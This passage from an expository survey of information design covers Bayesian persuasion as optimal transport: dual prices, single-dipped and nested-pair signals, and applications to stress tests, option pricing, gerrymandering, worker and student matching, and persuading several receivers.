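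The optimal signal also solves the classical transport problem between its own marginals, so the martingale constraint does not raise the minimum transport cost once the law of x is fixed at the optimal one. Any coupling of that law with the prior sends states to points of G, so its transport cost is at least the average of the minimum above, and the optimal signal attains this bound. Solving the transport problem between its own marginals is not enough to make a signal optimal. A signal that reveals nothing also does so, but it is optimal only if the prior lies on a line that does not slope upwards.

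### Straight pools across a rising curve

Dworczak and Kolotilin can say more about the pools when the prior has a density on a compact convex set. Let S be the set of means at which the price function p touches v. S is monotone by the tangent argument above, and it is also maximal. Suppose a point x outside S were in monotone relation to every point of S. Every tangent at a point of S would then be at or below v at x, so p(x) ≤ v(x). Since p is never below v, p(x) would equal v(x) and x would belong to S. The curve S therefore crosses the whole set of states, and an optimal signal can leave out only horizontal or vertical stretches of it.

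Now let S be the graph of a smooth increasing function f. A state ω can go to the point (t, f(t)) only if s = t minimises (ω₁ − s)(ω₂ − f(s)). The first-order condition is

ω₂ = f(t) − f′(t)(ω₁ − t).

This is a line through the posterior mean with slope −f′(t), so the pools are steep where the curve of means is steep, but slope the other way. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that such an f is optimal if and only if one can divide the states, up to a set of zero area, into segments of this kind, each with mean (t, f(t)) and containing only states for which t is the global minimiser. If neighbouring segments fan out, their wider end gets more weight in the mean.

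### Disclosing a weighted sum

The slope −f′(t) sets an exchange rate between the two coordinates. If the rate is a constant a > 0, the sender discloses aω₁ + ω₂. To see when this is optimal, write

4a·x₁x₂ = (ax₁ + x₂)² − (ax₁ − x₂)².

The sender would like the receiver to learn aω₁ + ω₂ exactly and nothing about the mean of aω₁ − ω₂. Under any signal, by Jensen's inequality,

4a·E[x₁x₂] ≤ E[(aω₁ + ω₂)²] − (E[aω₁ − ω₂])².

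Revealing the sum attains this bound if it leaves the receiver's estimate of the difference unchanged, that is, if the posterior means lie on a line of slope a. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that this condition is also necessary. The condition implies that the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so a must equal the standard deviation of ω₂ divided by that of ω₁.

The right ratio of standard deviations is not enough for optimality. Let the state be uniform on the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two coordinates have equal variances, so a = 1, but the average difference between them given their sum is largest when the sum is 1 and zero when the sum is 0 or 2. Revealing ω₁ + ω₂ gives the sender 25/96, or about 0.260, which is more than the 1/4 from full disclosure or the 2/9 from no disclosure. By the theorem, this is not the maximum. The inequality above implies that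 the maximum is at most 19/72, about 0.264.

For a Gaussian prior the condition always holds, because the sum and difference are independent when they are uncorrelated. With zero means, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, the optimal signal gives the sender σ₁σ₂(1 + r)/2, compared with rσ₁σ₂ under full disclosure. Kramkov and Xu solve this case and extend it to elliptical distributions, whose contours are ellipses. In the insider's market, the price rises by σ₂/σ₁ for each unit of total order. Dworczak and Kolotilin also credit Tamura (2018) with analyzing quadratic payoffs in any number of dimensions under strong symmetry assumptions on the prior.

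*Backward martingale transport maps and equilibrium with insider* (Kramkov and Sîrbu, 2023) allows many dimensions without requiring symmetry. The posterior means must then differ only in directions where the quadratic form is not negative, a condition that generalises monotonicity. In a market with several assets and Gaussian uncertainty, the response of prices to orders becomes a matrix, which is the unique positive solution of a quadratic matrix equation (an algebraic Riccati equation).

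### When the sender must randomise

Kramkov and Xu give a small example in which the optimal signal must randomize. The state is (−1, 1), (0, −1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. The best signal pools half of the mass at (−1, 1) with (0, −1) and the other half with (1, 0). The posterior means are (−1/3, −1/3) and (1/3, 1/3), and the payoff is 1/9. Feasible dual variables of −1/9, 2/9 and 2/9 for the three states also average 1/9, which proves that the signal is optimal. A deterministic signal, which always sends the same message in the same state, earns at most 0.

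If the prior has no atoms, deterministic signals can get arbitrarily close to the optimum but may not reach it. In another of Kramkov and Xu's examples, half the probability lies on the line ω₂ = −ω₁, at states (−r, r) with r > 0. For each of these states, two points on the optimal curve minimize the transport cost, (−r/3, −r) and (r, r/3), and the only optimal coupling splits the state evenly between them.

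States for which two separate points minimize the cost can lie only on strictly decreasing curves whose slopes stay away from zero and infinity. If the prior gives every such curve probability zero, a deterministic signal is optimal. If, also, neither coordinate takes any single value with positive probability, the optimal coupling is unique. These conditions hold for every prior with a density and are weaker than the usual condition in Brenier's theorem.

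### The unit square

Let the state be uniform on the unit square. Full disclosure gives the sender E[ω₁ω₂] = 1/4, and no disclosure gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Now suppose he reveals only the sum T = ω₁ + ω₂. By symmetry, both posterior means equal T/2, so his payoff is

E[T²]/4 = (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2)/4 = 7/24.

To check this with prices, guess that the posterior means fill the diagonal. The tangent to v at (t, t) has height tT − t² at the state ω. The highest of these tangents is the one at t = T/2, which gives

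p(ω) = (ω₁ + ω₂)²/4.

This exceeds v(ω) by (ω₁ − ω₂)²/4, so the prices are admissible. They are constant on each pool because the sum is constant there, and their average is 7/24. The signal therefore passes the guess-and-verify test.

The transport argument starts instead from the cost of sending ω to the point (t, t):

(ω₁ − t)(ω₂ − t) = (t − T/2)² − (ω₁ − ω₂)²/4.

The cost is smallest at t = T/2. The plan sends the states on the segment ω₁ + ω₂ = 2t to its midpoint, (t, t), so it satisfies the martingale constraint and is a disclosure rule. The pools have slope −1, as required when f(t) = t. The average cost is −1/24, and the sender's payoff is 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24.

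Subtracting the lowest cost from v(ω) gives ω₁ω₂ + (ω₁ − ω₂)²/4. This equals (ω₁ + ω₂)²/4, the price found from the tangents. The price of a state is thus the sender's payoff from revealing it plus the gain from pooling it.

In *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, Wang measures how far any other signal falls short. If s is the message and x the posterior mean, the loss is

7/24 − E[x₁x₂] = ¼ E[Var(T | s)] + ¼ E[(x₁ − x₂)²].

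Under full disclosure the receiver learns T exactly, and the whole loss of 1/24 comes from the gap between x₁ and x₂. The loss is also 1/24 under no disclosure, but it comes from her uncertainty about T, since her estimates of x₁ and x₂ are equal. Telling her only whether T is above 1 gives posterior means (1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 2/3) and a payoff of 5/18, which achieves two thirds of the possible gain.

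The loss is zero only if the message determines T and x₁ = x₂. The optimal distribution of posterior means is therefore unique, and it has no atoms, so no signal with finitely or countably many posterior means attains 7/24. But the optimal signal is not unique, because the sender can reveal |ω₁ − ω₂| as well as T, which tells the receiver the two coordinates without saying which is which.

Wang presents the example as a shopping platform that recommends products, where ω₁ is a product's value to the consumer and ω₂ is the platform's commission. The consumer's expected surplus, E[x₁²]/2, is 7/48 under the optimal signal, halfway between 1/8 with no disclosure and 1/6 with full disclosure.

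The same square also describes a market with an insider, in which the noise order ω₁ and the asset's value ω₂ are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The equilibrium price equals the total order. The insider orders (ω₂ − ω₁)/2 and earns the square of that amount. His expected profit is 1/24, which equals the sender's gain over full disclosure.

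## Receivers whose action is not the posterior mean, 2022 to 2026

The product payoff depends on two posterior means, but the receiver in that problem still acts on her expectation of a number, which many receivers do not do. Suppose a doctor chooses a dose a for a patient whose need ω is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If her loss is (a − ω)², she chooses the posterior mean, 1/2. If that loss is tripled when the need is 1, she chooses 3/4.

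*Persuasion and Matching*, which grew out of drafts circulated in 2022, covers any receiver whose action solves a first-order condition. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky call the problem "optimal productive transport" because the sender decides both which states to combine, as in production, and which action each state leads to, as in transport.

### Obedience in place of the martingale constraint

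Let u(a, ω) be the receiver's marginal utility from a higher action in state ω. For the doctor it is proportional to −a when the need is 0 and to 3(1 − a) when the need is 1. The main assumption is that her expected utility has a single peak in a whatever she believes. At belief μ she therefore takes the one action that solves

∫ u(a, ω) dμ(ω) = 0.

Two further assumptions are that u rises with ω, so the receiver wants higher actions in higher states, and that the sender's payoff V(a, ω) rises with a. Unlike v(x), V may depend on the state as well as on the receiver's action.

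The sender chooses a joint distribution π of actions and states whose marginal on states is the prior. A receiver who hears the recommendation a must want to follow it, which means that ∫ u(a, ω) dπ = 0 over every set of recommended actions. This obedience constraint becomes the martingale constraint when u(a, ω) = ω − a. With q(a) as its multiplier, the dual is to minimise ∫ p dμ0 subject to

p(ω) ≥ V(a, ω) + q(a)·u(a, ω) for every a and ω.

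The receiver's action is a Lipschitz function of her belief because a small change in the belief changes the expected marginal utility by a proportionally small amount, and the slope of that expectation in the action a is bounded away from zero at the solution. The sender's payoff is therefore also Lipschitz in the belief, so optimal prices p exist by Dworczak and Kolotilin's theorem.

For each action a, we can use p to find q(a). Each state that calls for a higher action (u > 0) gives an upper bound of (p − V)/u on q(a), and each state that calls for a lower action (u < 0) gives a lower bound by the same formula. The sender could pool any state of the first kind with any state of the second in proportions that make the receiver choose a. The average of p over that pool is at least the sender's expected payoff from it, so no lower bound exceeds any upper bound, and some q(a) satisfies them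 all.

An optimal signal sends ω only to actions that maximise the right-hand side of the dual constraint. With subscripts for partial derivatives, every state in a pool with action a satisfies

V_a(a, ω) + q(a)·u_a(a, ω) + q′(a)·u(a, ω) = 0.

Averaging over the pool removes the last term, so

q(a) = −E[V_a | a] / E[u_a | a].

E[V_a | a] is the sender's expected marginal gain from a higher action, and −1/E[u_a | a] is how much the action rises when the obedience constraint relaxes by one unit. If the receiver chooses the posterior mean, u_a = −1 and q(a) = E[V_a | a]. If the sender's payoff also depends only on the action, this becomes q(a) = V′(a), the earlier formula for posterior means.

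### Why two states per message are enough

For any signal, the sender can find another that pools at most two states in each message and leaves the joint distribution of states and actions unchanged. This is because an action a is optimal at exactly the beliefs that satisfy one linear equation, the first-order condition. The extreme points of this set of beliefs put weight on at most two states, and every belief in the set is an average of extreme points.

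Suppose the receiver chooses the posterior mean, and a message pools the states 0, 1 and 5 with equal odds, so that she chooses 2. The sender can replace this message with two others, one pooling 0 and 5 with odds of 3 to 2 and the other pooling 1 and 5 with odds of 3 to 1. The receiver still chooses 2 after either message.

The single peak is essential. Suppose the sender has three castles, one of them undefended, and the receiver may attack any two. If she learns nothing, she misses the undefended castle a third of the time. If a message narrows the candidates to two, she can attack both and is certain to win.

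Pairs are sometimes the most an optimal signal can use. If a pool contains three states, the first-order condition for a holds at all three with the same q(a) and q′(a). The rows of this matrix are then linearly dependent, and its determinant is zero:

| State ω₁ | State ω₂ | State ω₃ |
|---|---|---|
| V_a(a, ω₁) | V_a(a, ω₂) | V_a(a, ω₃) |
| u(a, ω₁) | u(a, ω₂) | u(a, ω₃) |
| u_a(a, ω₁) | u_a(a, ω₂) | u_a(a, ω₃) |

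*Persuasion and Matching* uses the term "twist condition", from classical transport, for the requirement that this determinant is never zero when ω₁ < ω₂ < ω₃ and a is too high for ω₁ and too low for ω₃. Under this condition, every optimal signal pools at most two states per message. In the example with states 0, 1 and 5, the sender could move a little of the mass at 5 from one of the two messages to the other, which raises one action and lowers the other. If the determinant is not zero, this changes his payoff to first order, so either the move or its reverse is profitable.

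When the sender's payoff depends only on the posterior mean, every entry in the top row is V′(a) and every entry in the bottom row is −1, so the determinant is always zero and the condition always fails. The sender then neither gains nor loses by splitting a wide pool, such as the interval of drug qualities above a cutoff, into pairs, so wide pools can be optimal. If the receiver chooses the mean but V depends on the state, the determinant is nonzero exactly when the three points (ω, V_a(a, ω)) do not lie on a line.

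By the same equation, some disclosure helps the sender in nearly every problem with three or more states, even if he and the receiver always disagree about which of two actions is better. Revealing nothing is optimal only if V_a, as a function of the state, is a combination of u and u_a at the action the prior induces, and a typical payoff does not have this form.

### Do riskier pools induce higher actions?

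When each message pools at most two states, signals can differ in whether pools of extreme states induce higher or lower actions than pools of moderate ones. A signal is single-dipped if a message that pools ω₁ and ω₃ always induces an action at least as high as any message sent in a state between them, so the action dips in the middle. A signal is single-peaked if such a message always induces an action no higher than any message sent in a state between them.

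A signal that is not single-dipped pools some states ω₁ and ω₃ at an action a₁ and sends a state ω₂ between them to a higher action a₂. The sender can move a little mass at ω₁ and ω₃ from a₁ to a₂ and a little mass at ω₂ from a₂ to a₁. This exchange is profitable if it lowers neither his payoff with the actions held at a₁ and a₂ nor the receiver's expected marginal utility at either message, and strictly raises at least one of these three quantities. Higher marginal utility leads the receiver to take a higher action, which the sender prefers. If a profitable exchange exists for every such triple, every optimal signal is single-dipped.

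For a receiver who chooses the mean, it is enough to use the mean-preserving exchange with which Beiglböck and Juillet obtained the left-curtain coupling, which is single-dipped. With ω₂ = λω₁ + (1 − λ)ω₃, each unit of ω₂ moved changes the sender's payoff by

λD(ω₁) + (1 − λ)D(ω₃) − D(ω₂), where D(ω) = V(a₂, ω) − V(a₁, ω).

This is positive if V_a is strictly convex in the state.

If the sender cares only about the action, the gain must come through the receiver. Suppose the receiver is considering a project of easiness ω, and t measures her lack of skill. The project succeeds if ω − t exceeds a random amount of bad luck, and she accepts it if she thinks success is at least as likely as failure. The action a is the highest t at which she accepts, and u(a, ω) is the probability of success when t = a, minus 1/2. If bad luck has a strictly log-concave density, such as the normal density, the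 sender can make an exchange that raises a₂ while keeping a₁ and the probabilities of both messages fixed.

The main theorem combines the two cases. Some optimal signal is single-dipped if u_aω(a, ω)/u_ω(a, ω) and V_aω(a₂, ω)/u_ω(a₁, ω) both increase with ω, for every a and every a₁ ≤ a₂. If either ratio increases strictly, every optimal signal is strictly single-dipped. Such a signal pools at most two states per message, and wider pools induce strictly higher actions. Similar conditions with decreasing ratios lead to single-peaked signals.

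### Nested pairs

Since pairs are enough, full disclosure is optimal if and only if the sender never gains by pooling two states, whatever the proportions. Suppose instead that he strictly gains by pooling any two states in some proportion, that the contact set is strictly single-dipped, and that the prior's support is the whole interval of states. The optimal pairs are then nested. The lowest state shares a message with the highest, and pairs of less extreme states lie inside that pair, down to a single state that he reveals. *Persuasion and Matching* calls this pattern negative assortative disclosure.

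The proof shows that any two pairs must be nested by ruling out the alternatives. If two pairs partly overlapped, each would contain a state of the other, and single-dippedness would require each to induce a higher action than the other, which is impossible. If one pair lay entirely below the other, each would have a revealed state inside it, because the pairs within any pair converge to a single state. The sender would then gain by pooling those two revealed states.

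If the prior has a density f, the optimal signal is unique and solves two differential equations. Let ω₁(a) and ω₂(a) be the lower and upper states that lead to a. As a rises, ω₁ falls and ω₂ rises. Obedience requires

u(a, ω₁)·f(ω₁)·ω₁′(a) = u(a, ω₂)·f(ω₂)·ω₂′(a),

which balances the mass of low and high states that join the pool at a. The other equation comes from the first-order condition at ω₁ and at ω₂. These are two linear equations in q(a) and q′(a), and the solution for q′ must be the derivative of the solution for q. For a receiver who chooses the mean, this becomes

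d/da E[V_a | a] = −[V_a(a, ω₂) − V_a(a, ω₁)] / (ω₂ − ω₁).

At the lowest action, the two states coincide. At the highest, they are the endpoints of the state space.

When pooling is not always profitable, the sender may have to randomise even though the prior has a density. Suppose, in the project model, that luck is normal, that t is normal with half the standard deviation, and that ω lies between −1 and 3. The optimal pools then combine −a and 3a in equal parts for each a between 0 and 1. If the density at −a is more than three times the density at 3a, there are too few high states to pool with all the low ones. The only optimal signal is then to reveal each negative state with some probability and pool it otherwise.

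### A log-uniform state

Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Online Appendices*, solve an example in closed form. The receiver's action a is the posterior mean of ω, and the sender's payoff is V = a/ω. The logarithm of ω is uniform on [−1, 1], so ω has density 1/(2ω) on [1/e, e]. The optimal signal is strictly single-dipped because the sender's marginal payoff, V_a = 1/ω, is strictly convex in ω. Since 1/ω is also decreasing, the sender gains by pooling any two states, so the pooled pairs are nested.

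The optimal signal pairs ω with 1/ω. Under this prior the two are equally likely, so the receiver chooses a = (ω + 1/ω)/2. If the state is 2, for example, she learns that it is 2 or 1/2 and chooses 1.25. Her actions range from 1, when the state is 1, to about 1.54.

Both differential equations hold. Equal amounts of the low and high states join each pool, and they lie at equal distances from a. The mean of 1/ω in the pool is also (ω + 1/ω)/2, so E[V_a | a] = a, which has derivative 1. The line through the points (ω, 1/ω) and (1/ω, ω) has slope −1, and the negative of that slope is also 1.

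The dual variables give a shorter proof. With q(a) = a, the right-hand side of the dual constraint is

a/ω + a(ω − a) = a(ω + 1/ω) − a²,

which is largest at a = (ω + 1/ω)/2. The smallest admissible price is therefore p(ω) = ((ω + 1/ω)/2)². Its average is 1/2 + sinh(2)/4, or about 1.407, which is also the sender's payoff. Revealing nothing gives him about 1.381, and revealing everything gives him exactly 1.

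This is also the product payoff of the previous section, with a prior on the curve ω₂ = 1/ω₁. The sender reveals the sum of the two coordinates and leaves their expected difference at zero. As on the unit square, p is the squared sum divided by 4.

### The same payoff with a different receiver

In a contest that Zhang and Zhou studied in 2016, two people compete for a prize by exerting effort, and each one's chance of winning is their share of total effort. Contestant A values the prize at 1, as everyone knows. Only B and the organiser know B's value, and the organiser designs a signal about it to raise total effort. Let ω be one over the square root of B's value, and let a be the square root of A's effort. The organiser's payoff is then a/ω, as in the log-uniform example, but A now chooses

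a = E[ω] / (1 + E[ω²]),

so that u(a, ω) = ω − (1 + ω²)a. The sign of the determinant in the twist condition is the sign of

1 − ω₁ω₂ − ω₁ω₃ − ω₂ω₃.

If B's value is always at least 3, every state is at most 1/√3 and this expression is positive. Kolotilin and colleagues show that the unique optimal signal then uses nested pairs, and that A works harder after the wider ones. If B's value always lies between 1 and 3, the expression is negative and A works harder after the narrower pairs. If B never values the prize more than A does, the organiser should reveal everything.

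### Stress tests and options

The theorem has uses well beyond disclosure, because a pool can be a district, a firm or a school as well as a message.

| Setting | State ω | Pool | Action a | Meaning of single-dipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | Quality of a bank's asset | Test result | Market price of the asset | Results that mix weak and strong banks bring higher prices |
| Option pricing | Later price of an asset | Possible later prices, given today's | Earlier price of the asset | Riskier assets cost more |
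| Gerrymandering | Partisanship of a voter | District | Strength of the district | Polarised districts are safer |
| Peer effects | Ability of a worker or student | Firm or school | Mean ability | Diverse firms or schools have higher mean ability |

In Goldstein and Leitner's 2018 model of stress tests, a bank faces a run if its cash falls below a threshold. It can sell its asset at the price the market offers after the test, or keep it and accept the risk. A regulator designs the test to make runs as rare as possible. With finitely many asset qualities, Kolotilin and colleagues show that some optimal test is single-dipped. Because the regulator's payoff jumps at the threshold, the general theorem does not apply, but the three-state exchange still works. Any price above the threshold prevents a run, and if a strong bank will sell at the lower of two prices, so will a middling one. The exchange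 therefore leaves the regulator no worse off, and repeating it eventually produces a single-dipped test, which groups the weakest banks that the regulator wants to rescue with the strongest banks. *Persuasion and Matching* acknowledges that a regulator probably could not run such a test in practice.

In option pricing, the problem is a variant of martingale transport. A contract pays V(a, ω) if an asset trades at a on one date and at ω on a later one, but here traders can buy call options only for the later date, perhaps because the company is not yet public on the earlier one. The distribution of a is then unknown, and the contract's highest possible price without arbitrage is the value of the sender's problem. The dual solution is again a hedge, which combines options that pay p(ω) with the sale of q(a) units of the asset at price a. The quantity q(a) = E[V_a | a] is what traders call the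 contract's delta, the sensitivity of its price to the price of the asset.

In the log-uniform example, the contract pays the ratio of the earlier price to the later one. The hedge costs about 1.407, and its payoff exceeds the contract's by

((ω + 1/ω)/2 − a)²,

which is never negative.

### Drawing districts

Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2026), in *The Economics of Partisan Gerrymandering*, study a party that assigns voters to districts of equal population to maximize its expected number of seats. A voter of type ω votes for the party if ω is at least the sum of a district-wide shock and an individual shock. The strength a of a district is the largest district shock at which the party still wins half the vote. In persuasion terms, V(a) is the probability that the district shock is at most a, and u(a, ω) is the share of type-ω voters who support the party at shock a, minus 1/2.

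Without uncertainty, the party's districting problem is the same as the prosecutor's problem. A party with 30 percent support packs 40 percent of voters, all opponents, into districts where it gets no votes. It spreads its supporters evenly over the other 60 percent of districts and wins each with exactly half the vote.

With uncertainty, and a log-concave density for voters' own shocks, every optimal plan is strictly single-dipped. John Friedman and Richard Holden had obtained this result in 2008 for finitely many districts. Moderate voters swing more than extreme ones, so if a moderate district and a polarised one are equally strong, an extra vote is more likely to decide the polarised one. The party therefore gains by moving favourable voters into the polarised district and unfavourable voters into the moderate one.

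Which voters the optimal plan pairs depends on the relative size of the two kinds of shock. Kolotilin and Wolitzky assume that both kinds have distributions of the same shape. They prove that if voters' own shocks have the larger variance, then in the unique optimal plan every district with one type of voter is weaker than every district with two. This is because the probability of winning is convex in strength for weak districts, which favours separating types, and concave for strong districts, which favours pairing them.

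As the variance of the district shock vanishes, a party with majority support pairs nearly all voters, and all its districts become equally strong. A party with minority support isolates its opponents and pairs the rest, much like packing and cracking. In numerical solutions for evenly divided voters, the party isolates moderates and pairs extremes if the district shock is larger than voters' own shocks. If voters' own shocks account for between 50 and about 73 percent of the total variance, the party isolates some voters of certain types and pairs others of the same types.

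Estimated from precinct returns in the 2016, 2018 and 2020 House elections, that share averages 98.6 percent and is at least 96.2 percent in every state studied. Most precincts split their votes much closer to 50–50 than to 100–0, as they would if individual shocks were large. As a result, the best simple plan, which either packs and cracks or makes all districts alike, gives the party at most 0.56 percent fewer expected seats than the exact optimum in any of these states. The pairs in the theorem are therefore optimal but add little in this application, which may help explain why actual gerrymanders look like packing and cracking. The model ignores legal limits other than equal population, such as the requirement that districts be contiguous.

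### Sorting workers and students

*Persuasion and Matching* interprets the dual variables as a market equilibrium in a model of schools with peer effects, where V(a, ω) is the value to a student of ability ω of attending a school whose students have mean ability a. The school charges her tuition q(a)(a − ω), so it subsidises students whose ability is above the school's mean and breaks even overall. The price p(ω) is the utility she obtains at the best school for her.

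These schools differ only in their students. In *Competitive Many-to-One Matching*, Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2026) replace schools with firms that also differ in productivity. A firm's output depends on its productivity θ and on the distribution of skill among its workers. If all firms are alike, assigning workers to firms is a persuasion problem, with workers as states and workforces as posteriors. If a firm's output is the sum of what each worker produces there, the assignment is a classical transport problem.

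When output is v(θ, z), where z is the mean skill of the workforce, the dual shows how the two problems fit together. Choose profits r(θ) and wages p(z) to minimise their combined average, subject to

r(θ) + p(z) ≥ v(θ, z), with p convex.

This problem becomes Kantorovich's dual if the convexity condition is dropped, and the sender's dual for posterior means if instead there is only one type of firm. Wages are convex for the same reason that the sender's prices are.

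Suppose that more productive firms gain more from skill, which favours sorting workers by skill, and that each firm has decreasing returns to skill, which favours mixing them. In equilibrium, more productive firms always hire workforces with higher mean skill. Ranges of firms that each hire workers of a single skill level alternate with ranges of firms that may mix skill levels. The marginal value of skill, v_z, is constant across each mixing range and never falls as θ rises.

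For example, let v(θ, z) = z + θz − z²/2. If firms are uniform on [0, 1] and workers on [1/4, 3/4], no firm mixes skill levels, and firm θ hires only workers of skill 1/4 + θ/2. This is the quantile map that solves the transport problem for squared distance.

Exchanging the two distributions makes workers more varied than firms. In equilibrium, firm θ employs a workforce of mean skill θ, wages are p(z) = z, and profits are r(θ) = θ²/2. No firm can do better, because r(θ) + p(z) exceeds output by (θ − z)²/2. Workforce means are uniform on [1/4, 3/4], and the possible workforces correspond to the signals found earlier for this pair of distributions, such as the modulo signal and the left-curtain coupling.

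Mean skill alone does not determine that choice. Kolotilin and Wolitzky settle it by assuming that firms of different productivity value skill in slightly different ways, and they show when the resulting assignment is strictly single-dipped, so that more productive firms hire more varied workforces. With the distributions above, this selects the left-curtain signal. Firm 0.3 hires workers of skill 0.225 and 0.325, and firm 0.7 hires workers of skill 0.025 and 0.925.

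## Several receivers and senders who can tamper, 2023 to 2026

The classical transport problem, in which both distributions are given, arises again when a sender speaks privately to several receivers, because he must decide how to correlate their beliefs. It also arises when a sender can secretly reassign messages but must keep the frequency of each message the same.

### Beliefs within a state

Suppose each receiver sees only her own message, and the sender's payoff v(μ₁, …, μₙ, ω) depends on the beliefs of all n receivers and perhaps on the state. The sender then cares how often each receiver holds each belief and which beliefs occur together. Bayes's rule seems to restrict both. For example, suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and each of two receivers ends up 90 percent sure of one state or the other. Each receiver then leans towards the wrong state 10 percent of the time. When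 they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most 20 percent of the time. Earlier characterisations of the feasible joint distributions of beliefs are complicated, and Dworczak and Martini had left open the connection between persuasion and transport.

Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2023), in *Persuasion as Transportation*, found that the difficulty disappears if one looks at each state separately. If τᵢ is the distribution of receiver i's belief, she holds the belief μᵢ in state ω with probability τᵢ(μᵢ) · μᵢ(ω) / μ0(ω). Some signal produces a given family of joint belief distributions, one for each state, if and only if every receiver has a Bayes-plausible τᵢ for which this formula gives the marginal distribution of her belief in each state. Within a state, the sender may correlate the receivers' beliefs in any way.

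To see why, suppose the sender draws one belief for each receiver from the joint distribution for the true state and tells each receiver her own. The receiver then compares how likely that belief is in each state. These likelihoods depend only on her own conditional distributions, so her posterior equals the belief she was told. In the example, each receiver errs with probability 0.1 in each state. The sender can make the two errors always coincide or never coincide, and the 20 percent limit follows from the separate error rates.

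The sender can therefore solve his problem in two steps. He first chooses τ₁, …, τₙ, subject only to Bayes plausibility for each receiver. Then, in each state, he finds the coupling of the conditional distributions that maximises his average payoff. This is a classical transport problem with given marginals.

The sender's problem is easy to solve when transport theory already supplies the best coupling. Suppose a public agency offers a service in two markets at a fixed price and must meet all demand. Demand in each market equals the consumers' belief x that the quality is high. Serving a total demand of Q costs √Q if quality is high and a third of that if it is low. Because an extra unit costs less when total demand is higher, the agency's profit is supermodular, meaning that a higher belief in one market adds more profit when the other market's belief is also high. The best coupling then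 matches high beliefs with high beliefs. Since the two markets are alike, the agency loses nothing by making one public announcement, and concavification solves the problem. If high quality has a prior probability of at least 1/2, the agency reveals nothing. Otherwise, it sometimes reveals that quality is low and raises the belief to 1/2 the rest of the time.

### Prices for several receivers

The dual has a price p(ω) for each state, as before, and a function gᵢ(μᵢ, ω) for each receiver. The problem is to minimise ∫ p dμ0 subject to

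p(ω) ≥ v(μ₁, …, μₙ, ω) + g₁(μ₁, ω) + … + gₙ(μₙ, ω),

where the average of gᵢ(μᵢ, ω) over states under the belief μᵢ must be zero for every μᵢ. Weak duality is immediate. Given her belief μᵢ, the states occur with the probabilities in μᵢ, so each gᵢ averages to zero under every signal, and the average price is at least the sender's payoff. Arieli and colleagues prove with a minimax argument that the lowest average price equals the sender's best payoff, and that optimal prices exist if v is continuous.

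With two states, 0 and 1, the condition on gᵢ leaves only one free function per receiver. If xᵢ is receiver i's belief that the state is 1, then gᵢ has the form qᵢ(xᵢ)(ω − xᵢ), which is the multiplier term for the martingale constraint in persuasion with one receiver. If there is one receiver and the payoff does not depend on the state, averaging the dual constraint under her belief eliminates g and leaves Dworczak and Kolotilin's dual. With several receivers, the constraint in each state involves all their beliefs, and no such averaging removes every gᵢ.

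For example, a manager has two workers and a project that is equally likely to be good (state 1) or bad (state 0). Each worker's effort is proportional to her belief that the project is good. In the bad state, the manager's payoff is the higher of the two beliefs. In the good state, information does not affect his payoff, which we set to zero. Revealing everything gives him 0. If he can make only public announcements, his best choice is to reveal nothing, which gives him 1/2 in the bad state and 1/4 on average.

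Private messages raise this to 1/3. When the project is bad, the manager tells one of the two workers, chosen at random, that it is bad and tells the other to carry on. When it is good, he tells both to carry on. A worker hears "carry on" whenever the project is good and half the time when it is bad, so on hearing it she believes the project is good with probability 2/3. In the bad state one worker always holds this belief, and the manager's payoff is 2/3.

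To prove that he cannot do better, let p(0) = 4/9, p(1) = 2/9, and, for both workers,

q(x) = max(0, 1 − 4/(9x)), with q(0) = 0.

In the bad state, the dual constraint is p(0) ≥ max(x₁, x₂) − x₁q(x₁) − x₂q(x₂). Since x − xq(x) is the smaller of x and 4/9, the right-hand side is at most 4/9. In the good state, the right-hand side is (1 − x₁)q(x₁) + (1 − x₂)q(x₂), and each term is at most 1/9, reached at x = 2/3. Prices of 4/9 in the bad state and 2/9 in the good state therefore satisfy the constraints, and their average is (4/9 + 2/9)/2 = 1/3.

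The same dual extends concavification. With one receiver, the payoffs for which revealing nothing is optimal at every prior are exactly the concave functions, so the concave closure is the smallest such payoff that is nowhere below the sender's own. Arieli and colleagues show that this description carries over to any number of receivers. If v is continuous, the sender's best payoff is

min over u of Σ μ0(ω) u(μ0, …, μ0, ω),

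where u ranges over the continuous functions that are nowhere below v and for which revealing nothing is optimal at every prior. The minimum is attained by functions of the form p(ω) − Σ gᵢ(μᵢ, ω). In the manager's problem, this function equals 5/9 in the bad state and 1/9 in the good state when both workers hold the prior belief, which again averages 1/3.

Ordinary concavity is too strong a requirement. Suppose the sender earns 1 if one receiver is certain of state 0 and the other is certain of state 1, and 0 otherwise. At a prior of 1/2, the concave closure over pairs of beliefs is 1. The sender's true value is 0, because one of the receivers would have to be certain of a false state, which Bayesian updating rules out.

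These results require the sender's payoff to depend only on the receivers' beliefs about the state, not on their beliefs about each other's beliefs. They are also less useful when only posterior means matter and there are many states. The sender can still correlate the means freely within a state, but Arieli and colleagues know of no simple test for which conditional distributions a single receiver's mean can have.

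### Players who respond to each other

In a game, what one player does depends on what she expects the others to do. Smolin and Yamashita (2026), in *Information Design in Smooth Games*, handle this by working with actions instead of beliefs. They mainly study concave games, in which each player chooses a number aᵢ and her payoff is concave in it. First-order conditions then describe her behaviour completely. Let uᵢ(a, ω) be player i's marginal payoff from raising her own action when all players choose the actions a. The dual is the one from *Persuasion and Matching* with one multiplier per player: minimise ∫ p dμ0 subject to

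p(ω) ≥ v(a, ω) + q₁(a₁)·u₁(a, ω) + … + qₙ(aₙ)·uₙ(a, ω)

for every a and ω.

Smolin and Yamashita interpret the multipliers as a contract. An imaginary agent sees the state, chooses everybody's action and receives the right-hand side as a payoff. A principal picks the functions qᵢ to minimize this agent's expected payoff. If the agent's best choices under some contract are also an equilibrium of the original game under some information structure, then that contract and that information structure are both optimal. This is because each added term averages to zero when players follow their recommendations.

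For example, let two people forecast a state with mean zero, each minimising her expected squared error, and let the designer maximise the expected squared gap between their forecasts. With qᵢ(aᵢ) = 2aᵢ, the right-hand side of the dual constraint is

(a₁ − a₂)² + 2a₁(ω − a₁) + 2a₂(ω − a₂) = ω² − (a₁ + a₂ − ω)².

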